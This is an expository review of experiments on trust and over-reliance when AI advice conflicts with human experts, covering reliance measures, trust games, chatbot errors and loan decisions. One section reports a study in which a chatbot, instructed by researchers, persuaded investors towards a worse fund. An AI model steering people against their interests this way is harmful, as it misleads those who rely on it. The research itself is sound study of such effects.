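# Trust in AI advice, over-reliance and harm to others when AI and human experts disagree

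## What trust, reliance and over-reliance mean, and how they are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now advise people on matters that doctors, lawyers, financial analysts and other experts used to handle. Many people consult both, and the two sometimes disagree. A paediatrician may tell a parent to wait out a child's fever while a chatbot recommends a trip to hospital. A loan officer may have a colleague's favourable opinion of an applicant and an unfavourable score from software. Whoever decides has to side with one adviser or settle somewhere between them. The consequences often fall on third parties, such as the child and the loan applicant, who neither asked for the advice nor made the choice.

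Psychologists, economists and computer scientists disagree about what studies show of how people handle AI advice that conflicts with a human expert's. Some hold that people follow AI too readily and that others are harmed as a result. Others think that people follow whichever adviser looks more accurate and, if anything, favour the human expert. A third view is that following the AI over the expert is often the right choice. The dispute is partly about facts, but much of it arises because studies use the same name for different measures.

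### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an action

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on an adviser whose advice may be wrong. Reliance is acting on the advice. Researchers have to ask people about their trust but can observe reliance directly. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, makes the same distinction.

Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but concludes that the adviser's recommendation is still the best option. A person can also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. People may also rely on a system for reasons that have little to do with trust, such as saving time, reducing workload or avoiding risk (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring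 and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*). Questionnaire answers are therefore indirect evidence about behaviour, and the link is moderate where researchers have checked it. For example, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between self-reported reliance and following the AI's recommendations.

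Researchers use the word "trust" loosely. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of experiments in economics, uses "trust in AI" for what this report calls reliance, and other authors call observed behaviour "demonstrated trust". When a study reports that a treatment "raised trust", readers need to check whether the researchers measured people's answers to questions or their behaviour.

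Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir proposed the usual division of trust into three types in a 2015 review of research on automation, and *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024) summarises it. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, whatever the context. Learned trust is their evaluation of a system based on past experience with it. Situational trust varies with the circumstances. In its narrow sense, it is trust in a particular system for a particular task at a particular moment, and this sense matters most when advisers disagree. Someone who likes new technology and has had good results from a chatbot with recipes may still not trust its advice on the dose of a child's medicine.

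Researchers measure these layers with different questionnaires. *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* measured dispositional trust with a six-item "propensity to trust" scale, on which people rate general statements about machines from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). It measured learned trust with a 12-item checklist that Jian and colleagues published in 2000, with ratings from 1 to 7. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reprints a version of that checklist about an automated decision aid, with items such as "The automated decision aid is dependable" and "I can trust the automated decision aid". Five of the twelve items are negative, such as "I am wary of the automated decision aid", so agreeing with them indicates less trust.

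The closest fit for measuring situational trust is a short set of items about the specific system the participant is using. Schemmer and colleagues used four such items, rated on a 7-point scale. One reads "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", and the others cover whether participants think they can trust the AI, expect dependable help from it, and believe it looks after their best interests. Participants answered once, after 16 tasks, so the score reflects the whole session rather than their trust during a particular disagreement. The item about best interests concerns goodwill more than accuracy, and none of the four concerns the interests of anyone but the user.

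Trust is calibrated when it matches how accurate the adviser is on the task at hand. The same score on any of these scales can be well calibrated for one system and much too high for another. To judge calibration, researchers therefore need to measure the adviser's accuracy as well as give people the questionnaire.

### The standard advice experiment

Most experiments on reliance follow a procedure that psychologists call the judge–advisor system, where the "judge" is the person who makes the decision. The participant answers a question alone, sees the advice, then gives a final answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) uses this procedure. In one of its tasks, online workers in Japan read a short profile of an American from 1990s census data (age, education, occupation, weekly hours and so on), predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year, and rated their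 confidence. They then saw an AI's prediction with a brief explanation, picked out the features the AI had highlighted, and made a final prediction. Each participant did this 50 times, with AI advisers that were right in 70% of cases.

Researchers need a participant's first answer to tell whether someone who ends up agreeing with the AI has followed it or would have given that answer anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance against correct answers and found that 20 of them collected a first answer. Collecting one can make an experiment less realistic, since people outside the laboratory often ask a chatbot before they have formed any view, and committing to an answer may make a person more stubborn. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or online workers, often on tasks outside their knowledge, which limits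 what the results can show about physicians or lawyers.

When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant first estimates 100, receives the advice 140 and settles on 130. The participant has moved 30 of the 40 units towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 30/40 = 0.75. A value of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means that the participant adopted it outright. (An appendix to Raees and Papangelis prints the fraction upside down, which would give 1.33 for the same case.)

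Scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A participant who moves past the advice to 150 scores 1.25, and one who retreats to 90 scores −0.25. According to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), such cases are rare, perhaps under 5%, and researchers commonly reset them to 0 or 1, whichever is closer. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. Across the experiments in a meta-analysis cited in the same paper, the average was 0.39, so people typically stay closer to their own first estimate than to the advice.

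Whether 0.39 is too low depends on how reliable the adviser is. According to *Context of advice*, a weight of 0.5, which averages the advice with the person's own estimate, is a sensible benchmark only if the two are equally reliable. In one experiment the advice came from a random number generator, so any weight above zero was too much. If the adviser is a real expert, 0.5 may be too low.

The same holds for single cases. In the worked example, the participant's revision cuts the error from 35 to 5 if the true value is 135, but raises it from 5 to 25 if the true value is 105. The weight of advice is 0.75 in both cases because it measures only how far people rely on advice. To find out whether they rely on it too much, a researcher also has to compare their estimates with the true value.

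### Counting right and wrong reliance

Many decisions are yes or no, such as whether to operate or grant a loan. The simplest measure for these is the agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the AI's. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that it doesn't separate people who followed the AI from people who already agreed with it. The switch fraction avoids this problem by including only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. It is the share of those cases in which the person changed to the AI's answer.

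Tasks with similar rates of agreement with an AI can have very different rates of switching to its answer. With a single AI adviser, participants' final answers matched the AI's 86% of the time in Tsuchiya and Baba's income task and 80% of the time in another task, where they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. But when participants had first disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 54% of the time on income and only 33% of the time on reoffending.

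Neither fraction distinguishes good advice from bad. Over-reliance is following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight cases. Raees and Papangelis set out how different groups of researchers classify them. The table shows the older, broad count beside the narrower one that Schemmer and colleagues introduced.

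| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Broad count | Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | correct AI reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | under-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate | correct self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | over-reliance |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | left out |
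| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | left out |
| right | right | right | appropriate | left out |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | left out |

The most serious difference between the two counts is how they treat a person who was wrong, received wrong advice and stayed wrong. The broad count includes this as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues leave it out because the AI only confirmed the person's existing error, and they see an ethical difference between that and an AI that leads someone to abandon a correct answer. The difference also matters for harm to third parties. If the loan officer would have refused the applicant anyway, the bad advice did not cause the refusal, although a better adviser might have prevented it.

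From the cases of disagreement Schemmer and colleagues build two rates. Relative AI reliance takes the cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right, and gives the share in which the person switches to the AI's answer:

relative AI reliance = switches to the right AI answer / cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

Relative self-reliance takes the cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong, and gives the share in which the person keeps the original answer:

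relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Suppose a participant starts out wrong in 40 cases where the AI is right, and switches to the AI's answer in 30 of them. Relative AI reliance is 30/40 = 75%, and the remaining 25% is under-reliance. In another 20 cases, the participant starts out right and the AI is wrong, and the participant keeps the right answer in 12. Relative self-reliance is 12/20 = 60%, and the remaining 40% is over-reliance.

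Researchers need both rates, because a participant who always follows the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance, and one who never follows it scores the reverse. They also need to know how often the AI is right. In the example, the participant gets 42 of the 60 answers correct (30 plus 12). Always following the AI would have given 40 and never following it 20, so the participant gained a little by choosing when to follow it. If the AI were instead right in 20 of the disagreements and wrong in 40, a participant with the same two rates would get 39 correct (15 plus 24), but would have got 40 by ignoring the AI altogether.

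Measured values vary a good deal by task. For a single AI adviser, Tsuchiya and Baba report a relative AI reliance of 0.59 and a relative self-reliance of 0.49 on the income task, compared with 0.36 and 0.73 on the reoffending task. So participants gave up a correct answer about half the time on income and about a quarter of the time on reoffending, although the advisers were equally accurate. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the caution on reoffending to its high stakes, which they had reminded participants about, but the tasks also differ in other ways.

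Schemmer and colleagues found an even stronger tilt towards self-reliance among 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. With plain AI advice, participants switched to the AI's answer in only 30% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where the reverse was true. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, the switching rate rose to 39% and the other rate hardly changed. The experimenters had picked the reviews so that the AI, which was 86% accurate on the full set, was right on exactly half. This gave them enough errors to study, but it also makes sceptical participants look wiser than they would in ordinary use.

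All these measures classify reliance by whether the advice turned out to be correct. Some researchers instead judge it by what the person could have known beforehand. Irlenbusch, for instance, defines over-reliance as following AI despite evidence that it is unreliable. The measures are also designed for questions with one correct answer and advice that the user either accepts or rejects. But a chatbot's reply to a legal question may state the law correctly and get the filing deadline wrong, and the user may adopt only half of it. Such a reply does not fit any row of the table, and Ibrahim and colleagues regard this problem as a reason to develop new measures for language models (systems such as chatbots that produce text).

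### Own judgement, source labels and head-to-head conflict

Even a perfect measure of reliance doesn't show what the alternative to the AI's advice was. In the standard experiment, the alternative is the participant's own judgement, and nobody else is involved. The best-known work of this kind is *Algorithm aversion* (2015) by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. Participants chose between an algorithm's estimate and a human one, which was either their own or another participant's. They became less likely to choose the algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it was more accurate on average. They were more forgiving of human mistakes.

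The phrase "algorithm aversion" soon came to mean a general distrust of machines, which is more than the experiments had shown. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out that participants in the control conditions of those experiments chose the algorithm more often than the human estimate. They also object to comparing reliance on AI with reliance on a person's own opinion, because people discount advice from almost anyone. People move about 30% to 35% of the way towards advice, when moving halfway would usually serve them better. A participant who gives little weight to an AI's advice may distrust the AI, or may just give too much weight to their own first answer.

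To separate these explanations, Logg and colleagues gave everyone the same advice and changed only what participants were told about its source. In their first experiment, 202 people estimated a stranger's weight from a photograph. All then saw the advice "163 pounds", one pound below the true weight. Some read that it was the average estimate of earlier participants, and others that an algorithm had computed it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true. The average weight of advice was 0.45 among those told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those told it came from people.

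Logg and colleagues named this effect algorithm appreciation and found it again in forecasts of song popularity and romantic attraction. Researchers asked to predict one of the results expected the opposite. The effect weakened when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Irlenbusch's survey treats aversion and appreciation as dependent on context, and the 2015 and 2019 findings are compatible because people may start out favouring an algorithm over a stranger and still drop it after watching it fail.

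The label design isolates the effect of the source better than any other because the advice is identical. It has two gaps for studying disagreements between AI and experts. First, the human in these experiments was usually another participant or an average of participants, not an expert such as a doctor. Logg and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Promberger and Baron in which people who imagined being patients followed a recommendation for an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. Second, a participant who sees a single piece of advice never has to reject one adviser to follow another. Someone may well give an algorithm more weight than a crowd of strangers but still follow their family doctor when the doctor disagrees with it.

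People choose directly between an AI and a human expert only in a head-to-head conflict, where one person sees the two recommend different things. An experiment of this kind can show which adviser participants side with and, if the correct answer is known, how often that choice is a mistake. It is harder to show why they made the choice, because the recommendations differ in content as well as source. A participant who picks the AI's recommendation may have found it more plausible or may already have held that opinion. Experimenters can control for content by swapping the labels, so that half the participants see recommendation A from the AI and B from the expert, and the other half see the reverse. They can control for prior opinion by asking participants for their own answer before showing them the advice.

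The quality of the advisers is a harder problem. Logg and colleagues object to comparing an algorithm with a single expert because they see no clear standard for how much weight one expert deserves. Participants who side with a doctor and those who side with the AI may both be reasoning soundly from different beliefs about doctors and computers. Unless the experimenters establish how accurate each adviser is on the cases at hand, and record what participants knew about that accuracy, a count of who sided with whom is evidence of preference but can't establish whether participants over-relied on either adviser.

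## The view that people follow AI too readily and others pay for it

One view is that people defer to AI advice when they have good reason not to, and that part of the harm falls on others who had no say. Most advice experiments can't test this because they lack either a benchmark for how readily people should follow the advice or another person affected by the participant's decision.

In an experiment reported in *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024), participants made decisions for real money that affected other people, and some received advice that they knew came from an AI. According to the abstract, simply knowing this caused people to over-rely on the advice, following it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. This frequently led to inefficient outcomes for the person advised and to "undesired effects regarding third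 parties".

This goes further than the algorithm appreciation that Logg and colleagues found. People may well be right to give an algorithm's estimate more weight than a crowd's, but following an AI's recommendation against their own reading of the evidence is harder to defend, especially if it harms someone else.

### A game in which refusal costs the partner most

Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner (2023), in *Overtrust in Algorithms*, describe the design. This is the same team's conference protocol, which spells two of the names differently. The game is a version of the trust game, which the economists Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995. Each round has four steps:

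1. The experimenters pair two participants at random.
2. One of them, the investor, has an endowment and either keeps it or hands all of it to the other, the partner.
3. If the investor hands it over, the experimenters triple it.
4. The partner either keeps the whole amount or returns half.

Economists usually call the first player the trustor and the second the trustee, because the first has to trust the second. The protocol swaps these names, so anyone comparing it with other work on the trust game should check which player each name refers to. The game's name refers to trust in the partner, not trust in the AI adviser.

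Suppose the endowment is 10 and the partner starts with nothing.

| Investor | Partner | Investor ends with | Partner ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps | has no choice | 10 | 0 |
| invests | returns half | 15 | 15 |
| invests | keeps everything | 0 | 30 |

If the partner returns half with probability p, investing earns the investor 15p on average, which is more than the 10 from not investing only if p is above 2/3. An investor who follows wrong advice and refuses a reliable partner ends up with 10 instead of 15, and the partner gets 0 instead of 15. The partner, who never saw the advice, therefore loses 15, three times the investor's loss of 5.

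Bad advice to invest hurts the investor instead. An investor who hands 10 to a partner who keeps everything loses all of it, and the partner gains 30. In this game, then, over-reliance can hurt the partner only when the AI recommends keeping the money. The losses can then be very uneven. If the partner would return half 80% of the time, an investor who keeps the money forgoes 2 on average (12 minus 10), while the partner misses out on 18 (the average of 15 in eight cases out of ten and 30 in the other two).

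The published experiment may have used different amounts. *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (Voorter, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, uses a simplified version of the task, and the answer options in its comprehension questions are €0, €10, €20 and €40. Those would fit a game in which the experimenters multiply a €10 stake by four. Investing would then pay on average if the chance of return exceeded 1/2, and wrongly refusing a reliable partner would still cost the partner more (€20) than the investor (€10).

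Schreck and colleagues chose an abstract game so that the results might carry over to decisions such as hiring and lending. Lending is a close parallel, because a loan officer who turns down a reliable applicant on an AI's recommendation loses the bank some interest and may keep the applicant from buying a house. But the partner in the game only misses a gain, and is also a player who can take the investor's money. Simulated strike decisions are a stricter test of whether reliance on AI harms outsiders, because the people at risk make no choice at all.

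### How the experiment defines too much reliance

In one predetermined round, the investor received advice on how to act, given the new partner's decisions in earlier rounds. A label attributed the advice to either an expert or an AI. The AI was a generative pre-trained transformer, the type of language model behind ChatGPT, and was instructed to base its recommendation on those earlier decisions.

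Schreck and colleagues judge over-reliance by what the participant could have known beforehand, not by whether the advice turned out to be wrong, because nobody can know for certain what a partner will do next. They treat following "counterintuitive" advice as a sign of overtrust. They identify such advice in two ways, by asking participants for their own intuition and by looking at what a control group without advice did after seeing the same history. They argue that participants had no grounds for deferring, because the advice came only once and no participant had seen it prove more reliable than their own judgement.

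I find this standard reasonable for extreme cases and weak for the others.

If a partner has returned half in every earlier round, an AI's recommendation to keep the money gives the investor little reason to stop investing. Near the break-even point, sensible people will disagree, and the control group's majority choice shows only what most of that group chose. Participants had also used AI systems outside the laboratory, and some may have believed, rightly or not, that a language model interprets such histories better than they do.

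Schreck and colleagues suggest reasons people might follow advice they think is wrong. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, participants obeyed an authority against their better judgement as long as they did not feel responsible for the result. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, some participants went along with a group that was obviously mistaken. People might also follow an AI adviser because they can pass responsibility to it. The protocol presents this as a hypothesis, and a higher rate of following AI advice would not by itself show that it is true.

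### From a label effect to a preference in a conflict

The 2024 experiment used a source-label design: each participant saw one recommendation, from either an expert or an AI, and the comparison was between the two groups. Voorter summarises it as showing that people "would even prefer ChatGPT advice over expert advice", which suggests that participants heard both recommendations and preferred ChatGPT's.

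Such a comparison can show that people follow an AI more often than an expert when each advises alone, but not which one they would side with if the two disagreed. Someone who sees two advisers disagree learns that at least one is wrong, and can use their own judgement to decide between them. Experiments on loan decisions test directly which adviser people side with by showing the same person both recommendations.

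Voorter's own experiment partly tests the label effect. The version with a human partner had 71 participants, 64 of them women, with an average age of just under 20. Most participants in the wider project were psychology students. In each of 32 advised rounds, participants saw a summary of a partner's last three moves and a recommendation, then chose "in" or "out". The advice was labelled as ChatGPT's in half of these rounds and as another participant's in the other half. A timer added pressure in the second half of the experiment.

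Neither the label (p = .551) nor the timer made a detectable difference. The estimated odds ratio for the label was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.18), where 1 means no difference. The sample was small, since Voorter had aimed for at least 104 participants, but the interval excludes the odds ratio of 1.5 that Voorter had planned to detect. A modest effect in either direction remains possible.

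Voorter suggests that the results may differ from the 2024 findings because the human adviser was a peer and not an expert. But if people follow an AI more than an expert, they should favour it even more over a fellow student, unless they think fellow students are unusually good at predicting one another. Other differences seem more likely to matter. According to Voorter, participants in the 2024 experiment saw ChatGPT's reasoning along with its advice and played against real partners who could let them down. The students saw many recommendations without reasoning, about partners they never met.

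The thesis is therefore evidence against the broad claim that an AI label is enough to increase reliance in any game of this type. It can't rule out that people prefer AI to experts, because it included no experts. It also can't show that people relied on either adviser to the right degree, since students who over-relied equally on ChatGPT and on their peers would have produced the same result.

### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

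Other research looks at what people do when a chatbot is wrong and there is no human adviser. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind easily. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

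Some participants worked alone, while others could consult an on-screen chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short, confident explanation.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory. Those with a chatbot opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they opened it, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with a chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including puzzles on which they never opened it. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

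The figure of 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot misled people. Its wrong answers were ones that people tend to give anyway, so some participants who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. Shaw and Nave did not record answers before participants saw the advice, so the figure includes these people. The drop in accuracy is a better measure, and it was 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles. If the chatbot affected only the 52.8% of puzzles on which people opened it, wrong advice lowered accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 points, a net loss of a correct answer on roughly a quarter of them.

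Another calculation complicates the view that people rely on AI too much. Participants with a chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, averaged over right and wrong advice, compared with 45.8% for those without one. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, but participants still did slightly better with it because they would have made many of the same errors themselves. They could have done much better by rejecting its wrong answers, but ignoring it altogether would not have helped.

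They also seem to have been largely unaware of the errors. Average confidence was 77.0% with a chatbot and 65.3% without one, and it did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to go along with its mistakes. Among participants who had opened the chat, each standard deviation increase in trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. Higher scores on a short intelligence test were associated with lower odds. Participants completed the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so part of the link may exist because people who had just relied on the chatbot rated it more favourably.

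In the second experiment, half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. Time pressure lowered accuracy generally, but did not reliably change how well people told right advice from wrong. Among participants who used the chatbot at least twice, those under time pressure solved 71.3% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Those without time pressure solved 80.0% and 20.4%.

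In the third experiment, with 450 people, half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. When they opened the chat and its answer was wrong, they rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed correct answers slightly more often. Shaw and Nave conclude that payment and feedback reduce surrender to the AI but don't eliminate it.

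| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback raised accuracy in every column. But a wrong chatbot lowered the accuracy of participants who received them by 18.7 points compared with working alone, and that of the others by only 11.7. The participants who received payment and feedback had more correct answers to lose. The comparison is rough, because each participant solved just one puzzle without the chatbot. The design also combined payment with feedback, so their separate effects are unknown.

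Only the participants had anything at stake in these puzzles, and no expert was available to contradict the chatbot. Shaw told the journalist Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that the experiments were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon" and not a complete map of how people use AI. Shaw also said that surrender can be adaptive and that the main issue is calibration. Irlenbusch similarly treats laboratory and online experiments in general as evidence of when and in which direction reliance goes wrong, not as estimates of how often it does so across all settings.

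### Steering investors towards the worse fund

Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave wrong answers that served no particular aim. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested a chatbot instructed to promote one option and compared it with human advisers who had a financial incentive to do the same.

Participants received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods. They first chose a fixed amount, between 15 and 100, to invest in an index fund each period. Then they chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value. Provider B took 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final value. For an investment of x per period, the final value is therefore proportional to:

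provider A: (x − 2) × 0.91

provider B: (x − 6) × 0.97

Provider B is better at x = 100, giving 91.18 against A's 89.18, while A is better at x = 45, giving 39.13 against B's 37.83. The two are equal at x = 66.7. Index returns multiply both results by the same factor, so which provider is better does not depend on how the market performs or how much risk the investor likes. The experiment therefore has a clearer standard for what counts as a mistake than the trust game does.

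The mistake is easy to miss, though, since only 63.7% of investors picked the better provider without advice. Investors who were offered advice could discuss the choice with an adviser in a text chat. The AI adviser was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, instructed to promote one provider chosen at random. In one version, investors knew only that the adviser was an AI. In another, they learned that their bank provided it and that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on their choice. The human advisers earned a £2.50 bonus if the investor picked the provider they were promoting, and investors knew that a bonus was at stake but not its size or which choice would trigger it.

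| Adviser | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral label | 34.4% | 87.2% |
| Chatbot, bank label | 35.2% | 90.0% |
| Lay person | 48.8% | 80.1% |
| Financial professional | 38.4% | 82.2% |

The neutral chatbot lowered the share of good choices by 29.3 percentage points when it promoted the worse provider, compared with about 15 points for lay advisers. The bank label had no significant effect, although Greubel and colleagues had expected it to make investors more sceptical.

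Bad advice swayed even investors who did well on their own. Among those who invested at least 67 units per period, 87.7% chose correctly without advice. That share fell to 48.4% when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse provider and to 70.5% when a lay adviser promoted it. Many of those who chose wrongly after this advice would presumably have chosen well without it.

The comparison with professionals is less clear. Professionals who promoted the worse provider did almost as much damage as chatbots that did so, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only 200 investors talked to a professional, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Its evidence that chatbots are more persuasive than experts is much weaker than its evidence that they are more persuasive than lay people. Greubel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Merkle in which people were more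 likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional.

It is also unclear whether investors deferred to the AI because it was an AI. They knew whether their adviser was an AI or a human, but the chatbots and the humans also wrote different things. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate each conversation for persuasiveness on a scale from 1 to 9, with the adviser's identity hidden. The chatbots averaged 6.22 and the humans 4.73. Controlling for these scores reduced the chatbots' advantage from 12.2 points to 2.2, or to 6.3 when the analysis also controlled for language style.

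This suggests that better arguments explain the result more than the AI label does, which fits poorly with the claim that knowing the advice comes from an AI is enough. But the same model wrote the chatbots' messages and rated them. Generative models tend to favour their own output, which Irlenbusch lists among the new problems for research on reliance, and this could have inflated the chatbots' scores.

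The stakes were also small. Choosing the worse provider cost someone who invested the full 100 units about 22 units on average, or less than 6 pence. People might check a recommendation more carefully if it concerned their pension. The chatbot misled investors because the experimenters told it to. When they asked the same model neutrally which provider was better, it was right 99% of the time, so investors who assumed its answer was honest were wrong only about its instructions. The investors themselves bore the loss, and in the bank version the other participant gained from it, so the experiment is about conflicts of interest and not harm to third parties.

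### Medical answers from GPT-3

An older study shows that poor AI advice can pass for good advice even when people don't know it comes from an AI. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Current systems have long surpassed GPT-3, so its error rate is only of historical interest. Four physicians checked its answers, and 56% met the researchers' standard for high accuracy. The other 44% counted as low accuracy, which included answers the physicians were mostly unsure about.

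The researchers recruited 300 lay people for three experiments. In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and did about as well as chance. In the second, they rated answers without knowing the source. On a trustworthiness scale from 1 to 5, the doctors' answers averaged 3.85, GPT-3's accurate answers 4.26 and its inaccurate ones 4.06. Only the difference between GPT-3's accurate answers and the doctors' answers was significant.

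Participants also imagined being the patient and rated how likely they would be to follow the advice. The average ratings were 3.68 for the doctors' answers, 4.00 for the accurate AI answers and 3.85 for the inaccurate ones, with no significant differences. Shekar and colleagues see a danger in this, because people seemed as willing to act on poor AI advice as on a doctor's. But no participant actually followed any of the advice, and the doctors' answers were short forum posts, some full of typing errors. Participants found them harder to understand than GPT-3's answers, which may explain much of the difference in ratings.

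The title's claim that people "over trust" AI also needs qualification. Participants in the second experiment didn't know that AI had written any of the answers, so they couldn't have been deferring to it. In the third, the researchers randomly labelled each answer as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels mostly had little effect, but people found GPT-3's accurate answers more trustworthy when they believed that a doctor had written them. Similarly, physicians rated GPT-3's answers lower than doctors' answers when they knew the source, but about the same when they didn't.

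## The view that people side with whichever adviser looks more accurate, and lean towards the human expert

On a rival view, people try to work out which adviser is more likely to be right and follow that one, and when they can't tell, they tend to side with the human. This fits the physicians who marked GPT-3's answers down once they knew the source better than the view that people defer to AI does. If this view is right, people over-rely on AI mostly because they overestimate how good it is, and we would expect them to underestimate it at least as often.

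Testing this view requires giving people conflicting advice from an algorithm and a human expert, which most advice experiments don't do. Lyvers (2024), in *Algorithm Versus Human Expert Recommendations Preferences in Decision Support*, ran three experiments that did, with a total of 1,413 online participants.

### A bank manager with two conflicting recommendations

Participants played a branch manager who had to approve or deny a single consumer loan. They read an explanation of the FICO score, a widely used American credit score, and then saw the applicant's score, which was marginal. The manager had asked a human expert and a computer algorithm for recommendations. Both had access to the same credit databases, neither gave reasons, and they always disagreed. Some participants saw the expert recommend approval and the algorithm recommend denial, while the others saw the reverse.

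In the first experiment, 207 people decided whether to approve a loan without knowing how accurate either adviser was. Most were apparently inclined to approve it regardless of which adviser recommended approval. When the expert did, 87.5% approved the loan, and when the algorithm did but the expert recommended denial, 70.9% approved it. Either figure alone would look like deference to the adviser who recommended approval.

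Neither figure means much alone, because the inclination to approve favours the expert in one half of the sample and the algorithm in the other. Combining the halves cancels most of it out. In all, 91 people followed the expert's advice to approve and 30 followed the expert's advice to deny, so 121 of 207 (58%) sided with the expert. Lyvers reports an odds ratio and writes that participants were 2.88 times more likely to approve when the expert recommended it. This is easy to misread, because the approval rates differ by a factor of only 1.2.

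Lyvers also gave some participants a more complex description of the algorithm, with more components and interactions, which made no detectable difference to their decisions.

In the second experiment, 406 new participants learned whether each adviser was 90% or 70% accurate. The counts below show how many followed the expert.

| Stated accuracy | Expert advised approval | Expert advised denial | Both directions pooled |
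|---|---|---|---|
| Both 90% | 46 of 50 | 16 of 51 | 62 of 101 (61%) |
| Both 70% | 42 of 50 | 19 of 51 | 61 of 101 (60%) |
| Expert 90%, algorithm 70% | 49 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 87 of 100 (87%) |
| Expert 70%, algorithm 90% | 22 of 52 | 6 of 52 | 28 of 104 (27%) |

When the two advisers were equally accurate, about 61% of people followed the expert, close to the share in the first experiment. That share rose to 87% when the expert was more accurate and fell to 27% when the algorithm was. Accuracy therefore mattered far more than whether the adviser was human. Changing which adviser was more accurate moved the expert's share by 60 percentage points, while the share at equal accuracy was only 11 points above an even split.

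Lyvers interprets the gap between 87% and 73% as an asymmetry, in which a good record helps an expert more than it helps an algorithm. The counts also fit a simpler explanation, in which participants gave both advisers equal credit for a better record and had the same modest preference for the human in every condition. The odds of following the expert were about 1.6 to 1 when the advisers were equally accurate, 6.7 to 1 when the expert was better and 0.37 to 1 when the algorithm was better. Greater accuracy therefore seems to have changed the odds by a factor of a little over four for either adviser. Participants' ratings, just before deciding, of how likely they were to approve the loan on a 7-point scale showed no asymmetry either.

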